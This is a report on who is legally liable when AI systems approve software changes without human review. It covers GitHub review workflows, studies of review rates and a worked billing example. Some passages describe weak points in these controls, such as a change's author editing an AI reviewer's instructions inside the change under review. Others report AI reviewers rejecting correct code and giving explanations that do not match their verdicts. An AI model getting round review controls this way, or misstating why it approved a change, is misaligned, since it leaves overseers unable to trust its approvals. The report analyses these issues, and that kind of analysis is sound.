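# Who is responsible for software changes approved only by AI reviewers: corporate liability, financial controls and tax law

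## What a code review approval records, and what the law looks for in it

Code review is the examination of a proposed software change by someone other than its author before the change takes effect. Nearly every significant change in professional software goes through it, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). For decades the reviewer was another programmer, but companies now also use AI reviewers, AI systems that comment on proposed changes or approve them. Anthropic, for example, released a test version of a set of reviewing agents in November 2026, as Smith reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026). Some companies require no approval other than the AI reviewer's, so a change can reach customers without any person having read it. In this report, such a change is an *unreviewed change*, even if an AI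 reviewer approved it.

When an unreviewed change costs customers money or puts a wrong figure in a company's accounts, who is responsible depends on the legal question. The law has separate rules for deciding who pays for the harm, what the company knew, whether its executives vouched truthfully for its controls, and who answers for its tax return. Few courts have ruled on AI code review, so most answers have to come from applying older rules by analogy. Much of the evidence for each question will come from the log of the review process.

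That log is fairly recent. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections, meetings in which a moderator led a small team through the code and let nothing pass until the team had checked every correction. According to Kamalı and colleagues, programmers moved these discussions to e-mail in the 1990s, which was quicker but left no structured audit trail. The discussions then moved to web platforms that keep the change, the discussion and the approval in one place.

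### From proposal to running software

GitHub is the best known of these platforms, and its workflow is typical. The author, a person or an AI coding agent, edits a separate copy of the code, called a *branch*, and saves the edits as a *commit*. Each commit carries an identifier, an author's name and a time. The author then opens a *pull request*, a proposal that shows line by line what would change.

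Automated tests run on the proposal, and the platform stores each result as a status check. A company can make chosen checks compulsory, but a check marked "skipped" or "neutral" also satisfies the requirement, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Anyone with write access can also set a check's status, unless the company accepts it only from a particular app. If the author is GitHub's own AI agent, Copilot, some of these automated jobs wait until a person clicks to let them run, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let the jobs run without that click, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

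A reviewer then opens the changed files and submits a comment, a request for changes or an approval. The log entry for an approval contains the reviewer's account, the verdict, the time, the identifier of the exact commit, and any text the reviewer typed. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the technical manual for these entries, a reviewer must enter text with a comment or a request for changes but not with an approval. Nobody can delete a submitted review, although its summary text stays editable. The entry does not record which files the reviewer looked at or for how long. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study of 77,949 merged pull requests by a company that sells a review tool, found that 62% of approvals contained no text. A reviewer who wrote nothing may still have read every line, but the log cannot show whether they did.

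The *merge* makes the proposal part of the codebase. The company decides in advance how many approvals a merge needs, whether the designated owner of the affected files must be among the approvers, and whether an approval lapses when the author adds new code. By default, these restrictions do not apply to administrators. A person can click the merge button or switch on auto-merge, which, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, merges the change as soon as the required reviews and checks are complete. Companies use such settings to enforce *change control*, their rule that software changes need authorisation, testing and approval before use.

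Deployment, the installation of the merged code on the machines that serve customers, often follows automatically. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, it takes 12 minutes on average, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Deployment logs can link a release to the pull request behind it. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company, used its log to trace each withdrawn release to the change that had triggered it.

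### The three jobs of an approval

An approval does three jobs at once, and while colleagues did all the approving there was little reason to tell them apart.

The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects. For this purpose, only how well the reviewer finds them matters, and an AI system may well do better than a tired engineer.

Requiring an approval also separates the author of a change from its approver. Accountants call this *segregation of duties*, and it means that whoever makes a change or a transaction may not also approve it. The rule has value even if the approver is no more skilled than the author, because a dishonest author then needs an accomplice. On GitHub, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot to write a change cannot supply a required approval for it either, and must find another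 reviewer. Automated approvals were a threat to this separation before today's AI reviewers existed. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops automated workflows from approving pull requests, because a user could have a script provide the "second" approval. GitHub left such approvals valid by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

Finally, an approval names someone who can explain the decision afterwards. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) described the pull request, which the company launched in 2008, as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". The most direct way to name that person is a *sign-off*, a recorded act by which an identified person approves or vouches for something. The Linux kernel project asks for one with every contribution. Engineers seem to distinguish this accountability from finding defects.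 In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), one participant said that the AI had found all the errors but still valued the other participant's review more, because a person had spent time on the code. The study concluded that AI feedback could not replicate the mutual accountability of review between colleagues.

A colleague who approves a change without reading it finds no defects, but the approval still comes from someone other than the author and records that person's name. An AI reviewer can find the defect without any person's name being recorded as the approver.

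### Four arrangements

Companies combine people and AI reviewers in four main ways, and the three jobs fare differently in each.

| Arrangement | Finds defects? | Keeps author and approver apart? | Names a person who can explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews with AI help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person approves on the AI's word | As well as the AI does | Yes, on the record | A name, often without a reason |
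| An AI reviewer approves under a rule a person set | As well as the AI does | In form; depends on who controls the AI's instructions | The author and the rule's maker, but no approver |
| One AI system writes, another approves, no person looks | As well as the AI does, with a risk of shared blind spots | Two systems, no second person | Only whoever ordered the work or set it up |

*A person reviews with AI help.* Unless an administrator changes the settings, Copilot leaves comments that do not count towards the required approvals, and a colleague decides whether to approve the change. The approval still does all three jobs. AI may help less than it appears to, since Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers with AI assistance report a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

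*A person approves on the AI's word.* In the log, this looks the same as careful human review. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, and a person can read that assessment and click approve without reading the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a more deliberate version, in which a "Review Responsible" decides whether the AI's review is enough, based on how critical or complex the change is. That person may not be able to explain the code but can explain the decision to rely on the AI, while someone who clicked out of habit can't explain either.

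*An AI reviewer approves changes under a rule a person set.* GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators allow Copilot's approvals and choose which files they cover. The option is off by default and has been in public preview since September 2026, so it may still change. Copilot's approval satisfies the review requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the open-source project PyTorch lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the project's maintainers, and Meta automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review.

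Under Vercel's published rule, an AI classifier labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and need human review, while low-risk changes can go through without it. During the trial, engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. That is decent evidence that low-risk changes of this sort can skip human review. But engineers revert a change only once somebody notices a fault, and a wrong invoice, unlike a broken web page, can go unnoticed for months. The rule also depends on correct labels, and the classifier failed to mark 7% of data-integrity changes as high risk. As a backstop, Vercel keeps a list of protected files that always require human review, whatever the label.

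The separation of author from approver can be weaker when Copilot is the reviewer, because Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenience for testing new instructions, but it also lets an author edit the reviewer's instructions in the pull request under review, unless the company guards the instruction files. Companies tend to name the author as the person who can explain a change. Intercom holds that the human who ships the code remains accountable for the outcome, and *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) has a section headed "You land it, you own it" ("landing" a change means merging it). These are company policies, which a court or a tax authority need not follow.

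*One AI system writes and another approves, with no person looking.* In the first four weeks of Intercom's wider rollout, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code for 497 pull requests that an AI system then reviewed, approved and shipped. In a vendor-sponsored survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, as Kerner reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026). *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should completely replace mandatory human review. Developers are more wary. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 of them at five companies, and one objected that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Using a different model for the review may reduce the overlap in blind spots, but the log still shows no human reviewer. GitHub met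 a small version of that problem in August 2026, when it extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. GitHub (2026) noted that in such a case "there's no Copilot-licensed account to attribute the review to", and billed the organisation.

Automatic approval may leave a fuller record than human review did. Vercel found that 52% of approvals under its old mandatory human review had no documentation. Its classifier now records quotations from the change, a rationale and a risk level for every pull request. Intercom stores the AI's comments, decision and test results, and argues that this gives an auditor the same evidence as before: "The 'who' may change, but the 'what' doesn't." That may be enough to check whether a process ran as designed, but several legal rules depend on who approved the change.

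### From a log entry to a responsible party

A company cannot act or think by itself, so the law holds it responsible through the people who act for it. *Attribution of conduct* is the legal step that treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. If a clerk knowingly sends out false invoices in the course of the job, a court may treat the sending, and sometimes the knowledge, as the company's. A court can start from a named engineer's approval in a similar way. When an AI reviewer gives the approval, no human has performed the act, and the court has to reason by analogy about how far attribution still applies.

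Other rules depend on different facts. *Vicarious liability* makes one person, typically an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee. A *non-delegable duty* leaves its holder liable for a breach whoever, or whatever, the holder used to perform it, so the reviewer's identity matters much less. *Certification* is a formal statement by a named officer that a report is accurate or that controls meet a legal standard. It puts a human name on the result even if the review log contains none. These definitions are conventional, but their application to AI reviewers mostly is not. A name in GitHub's approval field is evidence under any of them, but it is not decisive under any.

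People use "tax attribution" to mean three different things. It can mean who answers for a tax return, which concerns the taxpayer and those who prepare or sign the return. It can also mean who must approve an official act, such as a tax authority's decision to penalize a company, in which case the missing human reviewer would be a government official. Or it can mean *profit attribution*, which assigns a multinational's income to the countries and group companies where it was earned. A ruling that some of a group's profit belongs in Ireland does not settle who should have caught a faulty line of code.

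### The billing example

One invented case can illustrate all these questions. A US-listed company sells software subscriptions at home and through foreign subsidiaries. It rents an AI coding agent and an AI reviewer from suppliers. Some months ago, an engineering manager with administrator rights allowed the AI reviewer to approve changes anywhere in the codebase and set approved changes to merge automatically.

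The manager had narrower options. The platform would have let the company exclude the billing files from the AI reviewer or require a named team to approve changes to them. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes the second control for sensitive files. The company used neither control, although the risk is well known in the industry. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, observes that a one-line change to billing can carry more risk than a much larger update to documentation.

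A developer asks the agent to change how the billing module handles customers who switch plans mid-month. The agent rewrites part of the module. The automated tests pass because none of them covers the cases the new code gets wrong. The AI reviewer approves the change as low risk in a short note, the platform merges it, and the new code is running within the hour. No one, including the developer, ever opens the pull request.

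The new code has two faults. It bills some customers for both their old and new plans over the same days, so they overpay by $300,000 in total. It also gives certain correct invoices a status code that the accounting system does not import, so $5 million of genuine sales never reaches the ledger. The company prepares its annual accounts and its US tax return from that ledger, so both omit the $5 million. The chief executive and chief financial officer, who certify the annual report, and the officer who signs the tax return have not heard of the change.

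Months later a customer complains, and an engineer traces the double charge to the pull request. The log lists the coding agent's account as the author and the AI reviewer's account as the approver. It also records the commit, the times, the passing tests and the note about low risk. The developer's name appears on the original request, and the manager's name appears in the settings history.

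## How often people still review, and how responsibility shifts

In the billing example, no person opened the pull request. Many programmers worry that such changes are becoming normal and eroding accountability. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one practitioner: "when no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it".

The worry is that people review fewer changes than they used to, and that they feel less responsible for a change once an AI system reviews it. Researchers can test the first claim by counting reviews in public logs, and the results are mixed. The best evidence on the second is a pair of interview studies, which suggest that a programmer with an AI reviewer still feels responsible, but alone in that responsibility.

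### What the public logs show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used AIDev, a public collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that identifies which ones coding agents wrote. They included only projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. Because some projects review far more strictly than others, the main comparison covers only projects that had received pull requests from both AI agents (9,616) and people (5,574). The researchers also removed 1,044 pull requests that the collection had wrongly listed as human work.

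In these projects, AI-written pull requests received a review slightly more often than human-written ones (71.08% against 65.48%). But of the AI-written pull requests that received a review, 57.63% were reviewed only by AI agents, 8.08% only by people, and the rest by both. The table restates the results as shares of all pull requests, including unreviewed ones.

| Who left a recorded review | AI-written pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
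|---|---|---|
| No one | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

The last two rows add up to about 30% in the first column and 31% in the second, so people took part in review about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the change. About seven in ten pull requests of either kind have no recorded human review. The study has no figures from before AI reviewers existed, so it cannot show how much of this is new.

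About 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction has visited the pull request but may not have judged the change.

The main weakness of these counts is that a log shows only what people typed. A maintainer can read every line and merge the change without commenting, but Duma and colleagues class all pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even those that a person silently approved. That group could be large, since Reviewsaur found that 62% of approvals contain no text. Duma and colleagues also overcount reviews by including comments that say only "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The 30% therefore measures visible participation, and the share of changes that a person actually examined could be higher or lower.

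### A trend towards more human review

Agarwal and colleagues followed projects over time and found people reviewing more AI-written changes. They sampled 3,000 public repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), each with at least ten stars and with both AI-written and human-written pull requests in 2025. They could retrieve 2,860 of them, with more than 2.5 million pull requests up to February 2026. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with AI-written changes merged all of those changes without human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 13%.

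That measure is rather coarse, since a repository leaves the 34% group as soon as a person reviews one AI-written change. It can also fall just because agents write more changes. If each AI-written change had a 50% chance of going unreviewed, a repository that merged one in a month would have a 50% chance of being in the group, while one that merged five would have a 3% chance. The study also reports a measure without this flaw, the share of merged AI-written changes without human review across all repositories together. That share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. For human-written changes, it stayed near 14% throughout.

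The study also found that the median time from opening an AI-written pull request to merging it rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, which fits the same trend. Projects also seem to choose what to check. Those that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of AI-written changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes. This is similar to Vercel's rule of reserving human attention for risky changes, although these projects may have no written rule.

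Evidence on how closely people review AI-written code is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

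### How both studies can be right

Duma and colleagues find no visible human participation in 70% of AI-written pull requests, while Agarwal and colleagues find no human review of 12% of them. The two studies define a review differently, but that cannot explain the gap, because both figures leave AI reviews out. Duma and colleagues count a comment from an AI agent as a review, which is why they can report a review rate of 71% when people took part in only 30% of cases. For Agarwal and colleagues, only a person's review counts, so a change that only an AI reviewer has examined is unreviewed. This report uses "unreviewed" in the same way.

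Part of that gap probably arises because the studies count different pull requests. The 12% covers only merged changes, whereas the 70% also covers proposals that people abandoned, perhaps without anyone looking at them. The studies also cover different dates and projects. The 12% is the end point of a steep fall, and Agarwal and colleagues themselves found over 50% in mid-2025. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes.

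Even within one dataset, the share of pull requests reviewed only by AI can depend heavily on what counts as a review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev, but started from comments attached to particular lines of code and excluded bots that only run tests or other routine jobs. AI reviewers were the only reviewers in 281 (9%) of its 3,109 AI-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted review activity more broadly and put the corresponding share for AIDev's popular projects at 59%. Anyone who cites a figure for "AI-only review" in a dispute can therefore expect the other side to have a very different one.

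For legal purposes, the more important ambiguity concerns the person who told the agent to write the change. Agarwal and colleagues treat that developer as the pull request's author and count a review by the author as human review. Averaged across projects over the whole period, the results look like this:

| People who took part in the review | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
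| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| At least one other person | 25.4% | 48.0% |

(The 34.5% is higher than the 12% above because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.)

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of AI-written changes had independent human review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, the developer has checked their own work, and the share with independent review drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The second fits better with segregation of duties and with GitHub's rules on who may approve Copilot's work.

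By early 2026, people were reviewing a growing share of AI-written changes in public projects, so the first claim is too simple, at least for those projects. AI-written changes more often lack a second person who did not order the change and can be asked about it afterwards.

### Whom a programmer answers to

In two studies led by Adam Alami of the University of Southern Denmark, researchers asked engineers how an AI reviewer affects their sense of responsibility. For the earlier study, *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 engineers in late 2023 and January 2024 about why they felt answerable for their code. The engineers cited personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation.

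In February 2024 the researchers tested these answers in four online focus groups with 23 participants. In the first hour of each session, participants reviewed prepared code together, in roles such as junior developer or team lead. In the second hour, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had brought from their own work. ChatGPT was running GPT-4 at the time.

With human reviewers, the participants moved from talking about "my" code to talking about what "we" owed each other. One said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". Participants did not share responsibility with ChatGPT in this way. One said that if a language model reviewed the code, "I'll be the only person responsible", since nobody can hold the model to account. Another expected less accountability overall because no one's reputation was at stake. Many participants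 praised ChatGPT's comments, and all used language models daily, so poor reviews were not the main reason for the difference. They did complain that ChatGPT had not seen the rest of the codebase.

*Engagement in Code Review* followed up on the question with 20 engineers. Each submitted code and received written reviews from anonymous fellow participants and one from ChatGPT, this time running GPT-4o. Alami interviewed all 20 in September 2024 and 15 of them again in August 2025. The engineers described accountability as an obligation to the team when colleagues reviewed their code, and as a matter of their own professional standards when ChatGPT did. One said that relying on ChatGPT leaves "no one to blame but myself when things go wrong", and another always cross-checked its advice before acting on it.

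Some programmers took on the share of responsibility that a colleague would have carried, so these findings do not show that programmers stop caring. But a programmer's private decision to check the AI's work leaves nothing in the log unless the programmer writes it down. That makes it harder to use as evidence than a conversation with a colleague, which gives the company a second witness and often a written exchange.

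Both studies are small, and neither claims to be representative. The participants were paid recruits from online platforms who reviewed strangers' code, so they had no real team to let down. The focus groups took place live, unlike most code review, and the prepared code was simpler than professional code. The models are now old, and the statements about accountability quoted from the second study all come from its first round, in 2024. The studies also measure how responsible people feel, which does not determine whether a court would hold them liable.

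The studies are also limited as evidence for the cases in this report because the participants brought their own code and read the AI's comments on it. In the billing example, an agent wrote the code and the developer read neither the code nor the review. A professional standard can protect customers only if somebody applies it to the change, and the studies did not test what happens to the feeling of responsibility when nobody does.

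More recent evidence suggests that programmers are trying to bring people back into the review process. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents did not reject these on principle, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a contributor who answers questions and will maintain the code after it is merged. These are stated preferences, partly about hypothetical scenarios, so actual behaviour may differ. Some projects have turned similar demands into rules. The same article cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

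### How often AI reviewers are wrong

If AI reviewers caught nearly every defect, the lack of a second human reviewer would matter less for customers, though it would still matter for proof. An AI reviewer can fail by rejecting correct code or by accepting faulty code.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested for both. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three public test sets and paired a correct solution to each with a faulty one. They then asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met its written requirement. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

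The models frequently rejected correct code. They made more wrong judgments when the prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Jin and Chen suggest that such prompts push a model towards finding fault. The models also accepted some of the faulty code, and their explanations did not always support their verdicts. The written rationales that companies such as Vercel now store with each automatic decision may therefore not show why the AI reached its verdict.

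In a fully automatic process, a wrong rejection can do more than delay a good change, because the coding agent may respond by rewriting code that was already right. Jin and Chen propose running both the original code and the AI's "correction" against tests and using the results to decide whether the objection was sound. But this check is only as reliable as the tests, and in the billing example no test covered the cases that the new code got wrong.

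These results do not apply directly to the AI reviewers of late 2026. The tasks were short Python functions, whereas a billing module depends on many other files. All five models are also older than the ones companies now tend to use, and a current AI reviewer may be able to run the code and search the rest of the codebase. Most of the available figures on systems in real use come from the companies that built or bought them. In one of the more informative trials, Vercel counted reverted changes and wrong risk labels but did not plant known defects to see how many got through.

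Some vendors and users do report such tests. According to one text in the collection of Agarwal and colleagues, CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, caught about 82% of planted bugs, with a false-positive rate of 15%. Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and the researchers warn that their collection contains vendors' advocacy. Other practitioners in the collection complain that automated review catches style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Agarwal and colleagues treat the effect of fully automated review on code quality as contested.

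The comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues is closer to everyday practice. AI agents wrote all the pull requests in it, so the AI reviewers were checking the work of other AI systems. Of the pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers, 45.20% were eventually merged, compared with 68.37% of those with comments only from people. The researchers also examined the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that had been closed without a merge. In 60% of these, fewer than about a third of the AI's comments raised a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. The researchers classed the other comments as noise.

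The study concludes that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them, but the data support that only weakly. People may choose to comment on changes they already want, and some pull requests may have been abandoned for good reason. Keywords helped decide which comments were substantial, so a useful remark in unusual words could count as noise. A security scanner, which is not meant to give a general review, accounted for 36 of the 98 cases. The AI reviewers in the sample only commented and never approved a change by themselves, so the study cannot show how well they would do with the power to approve that GitHub began offering for Copilot in September 2026.

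When one model reviews another's work, the two may make the same mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI reviewers often check code written by the same provider's product. Jin and Chen cite earlier research in which models acting as judges favoured answers that resembled their own. Neither study measures how many defects AI reviewers miss for this reason. A company that claims its AI reviewer is independent of its coding agent would therefore need its own tests to prove it.

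### What public projects cannot show about companies

Nearly all of these counts come from public repositories, while most of the software that issues invoices and keeps accounts is private. Public projects often depend on volunteers and accept changes from strangers, whereas a company's programmers are employees or contractors, and its change-control rules may require approvals that no volunteer project would. Colleagues can also review a change together in person or on a call, which GitHub logs don't record. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private code. Every project in their sample had received at least one AI-written pull request, so the sample does not represent projects that receive none.

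Most research inside companies is about what developers prefer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two versions of an AI review tool at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Developers generally preferred AI-led reviews, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Dorner and colleagues asked developers at five companies what they expected of code review in the future, so the answers provide little evidence of how many changes people examine today.

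The companies that publish counts are usually proud of their automation. Vercel reports that 58% of pull requests in its largest codebase merge without human review, several times the rate that Agarwal and colleagues found for public projects in February 2026. Vercel chose that policy, and a bank might have a rate near zero. In a lawsuit over the billing fault, neither published figure would be strong evidence about the company being sued. The parties would need that company's own logs to establish how many changes to the billing module a person had examined.

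## When an AI reviewer's act counts as the company's act

In the billing example, the log lists an AI reviewer's account as the approver of the faulty change. If a careless employee had approved it, the overcharged customers could have relied on the rule that an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. That rule does not cover an AI reviewer, because English and American law both treat a computer program as a tool, which cannot commit a wrong. The company may still be liable, but only because of something that it or one of its people did or promised.

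### Why vicarious liability stops at the first step

The modern English rule on vicarious liability comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). A woman had sued the Jehovah's Witnesses because one of their elders raped her. Lord Burrows, who wrote the judgment, explained that vicarious liability is unusual because it makes a defendant liable for a *tort* (a civil wrong such as negligence or assault) committed by a third party, even if the defendant did nothing wrong and owed the claimant no duty.

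A claimant therefore needs four things:

1. a legal person other than the defendant;
2. a relationship between that person and the defendant that is employment or akin to it;
3. a tort by that person;
4. a close enough connection between the tort and the work that the person was authorised to do.

Courts usually speak of two stages, the relationship and the connection, because in ordinary cases nobody disputes that the wrongdoer is a person. In *BXB*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that an elder's position was akin to employment, because elders did work that the organisation assigned to them, within a hierarchy that could appoint and remove them. But the claim failed on the connection, because the elder was not carrying out any of his duties when he committed the rape.

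The customers cannot hold the company liable for a tort by the AI reviewer, because the reviewer is not a legal person. It cannot owe anyone a duty of care, so it cannot commit the tort. It would otherwise fit the relationship and connection requirements fairly well, since the company assigns its work, an administrator can install or remove it, and the engineering manager authorised it to approve changes.

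The customers' lawyers might look for someone else to substitute for the AI reviewer. The table shows the four steps applied to the candidates in the billing example.

| Step | AI reviewer | Its supplier | Engineering manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person? | No | Yes, a company | Yes |
| Employed, or nearly so? | Resembles it | No, an independent contractor | Yes |
| Committed a tort? | Cannot | Only if careless and under a duty to the customers | Only if careless and under a duty to the customers |
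| Close connection with the work? | Would be easy to show | Does not arise | Yes, configuring the platform was part of the job |

The supplier is excluded at the second step because vicarious liability does not extend to true independent contractors. American law has a similar general rule. That leaves the company's own staff, namely the manager who switched on automatic approval and the developer who never opened the pull request. When an AI reviewer approves a change, the search for a careless person therefore shifts from the moment of approval to the earlier day when somebody changed the settings.

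### What the UK Legal Statement adds

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce came to the same conclusion about AI systems in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, whose final version appeared in July 2026. The taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. The Statement covers unintended harm under English private law. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), Vos said that the Statement's principles might seem obvious to common lawyers but that many other people were uncertain how they would apply to AI.

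The Statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker belonged to the expert group behind the new Statement and so is not a neutral judge of its authority. Few disputes over AI harm have reached the English courts, so for now the Statement is best read as expert opinion on how settled rules would apply.

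According to the taskforce, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one negligently. Whittaker says the analysis is the same as for any other act of an employee.

A company can also be negligent itself, for example by deploying an unsuitable system or supervising it badly. According to the law firm Freshfields in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes when it acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on what the system can do and how closely people supervised it, or should have. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains the reasoning with the taskforce's comparison to a child. A child's deliberate act does not usually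 break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm, and an AI system's independent "decision" need not break it either. The billing company would struggle to argue that its AI reviewer's mistake was unforeseeable, because missing a defect is the most common way for any reviewer to fail.

Poor records may weaken a company's defence, because English judges sometimes read a claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggested that this could apply to a developer that failed to record certain inputs it should have recorded. By analogy, if a company had a duty to log why its AI reviewer approved a change and did not, a court could decide the unrecorded facts in the customer's favour.

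### Duties that a company cannot hand over

The final Statement also discusses non-delegable duties, which the taskforce's draft left out. Such a duty is the defendant's own, so the claimant does not need to identify a wrongdoer who resembles an employee.

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The teacher and the lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, so the council was not vicariously liable for them. The court still let the claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the council had taken on a duty to ensure that the lessons were conducted carefully, whoever conducted them.

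Lord Sumption identified five features of such cases. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs its duty. The defendant has delegated an integral part of that duty. The delegate has been negligent in performing that part.

The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. According to Mishcon de Reya, this holds even if the trust was not negligent in using the tool. The trust could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech old law part 2*).

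The example leaves a difficulty unresolved, because Lord Sumption's last feature assumes a negligent delegate and an AI system cannot be negligent. If the developer built the tool carelessly, the trust can be held liable for that carelessness. But if the developer and the trust both took proper care and the tool still misread a scan, the trust may not have breached its duty, because it has to ensure that care is taken but does not have to guarantee the result.

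The overcharged customers are unlikely to establish a non-delegable duty in negligence. Adults and businesses that subscribe to software are not in the seller's custody or care, and Lord Sumption stressed that such duties are exceptional. The customers have a better argument in contract because, as he noted, a company that agrees to do a job with care is normally responsible for the care taken by anyone it brings in to do it.

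### Several careless parties, including the claimant

Normally, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened *but for* the defendant's breach. In the billing example, the coding agent introduced the fault and the AI reviewer missed it. Better work by either would have prevented the overcharge, so the test can still be met, though the opacity of the models may make the facts harder to prove.

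The test can fail if a company uses more reviewers. Suppose it rents three AI reviewers from three suppliers and merges any change that two of them approve. If all three suppliers were careless and all three systems approve a faulty change, each supplier can argue that its own care would have made no difference, because the other two approvals were enough.

English law addresses this through the principle of *material contribution to damage*. If several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, the claimant may only have to show that a party's contribution was material. The taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why this could not apply to AI, according to Mishcon de Reya. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the taskforce's example, in which two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together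 push the pollution over a threshold. The principle helps only against parties that breached a duty, so it cannot support a negligence claim where three carefully built reviewers happened to make the same mistake.

If the claimant was also careless, *contributory negligence* reduces the damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the responsibility. One of the taskforce's examples is a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A business customer that ignored double charges for months could therefore lose part of a negligence claim, though never all of it. The defence might lead to a larger reduction if the software company sued the supplier of its AI reviewer, because the supplier would point out that the company could have excluded the billing files from automatic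 approval and did not.

### American law: a tool with a user

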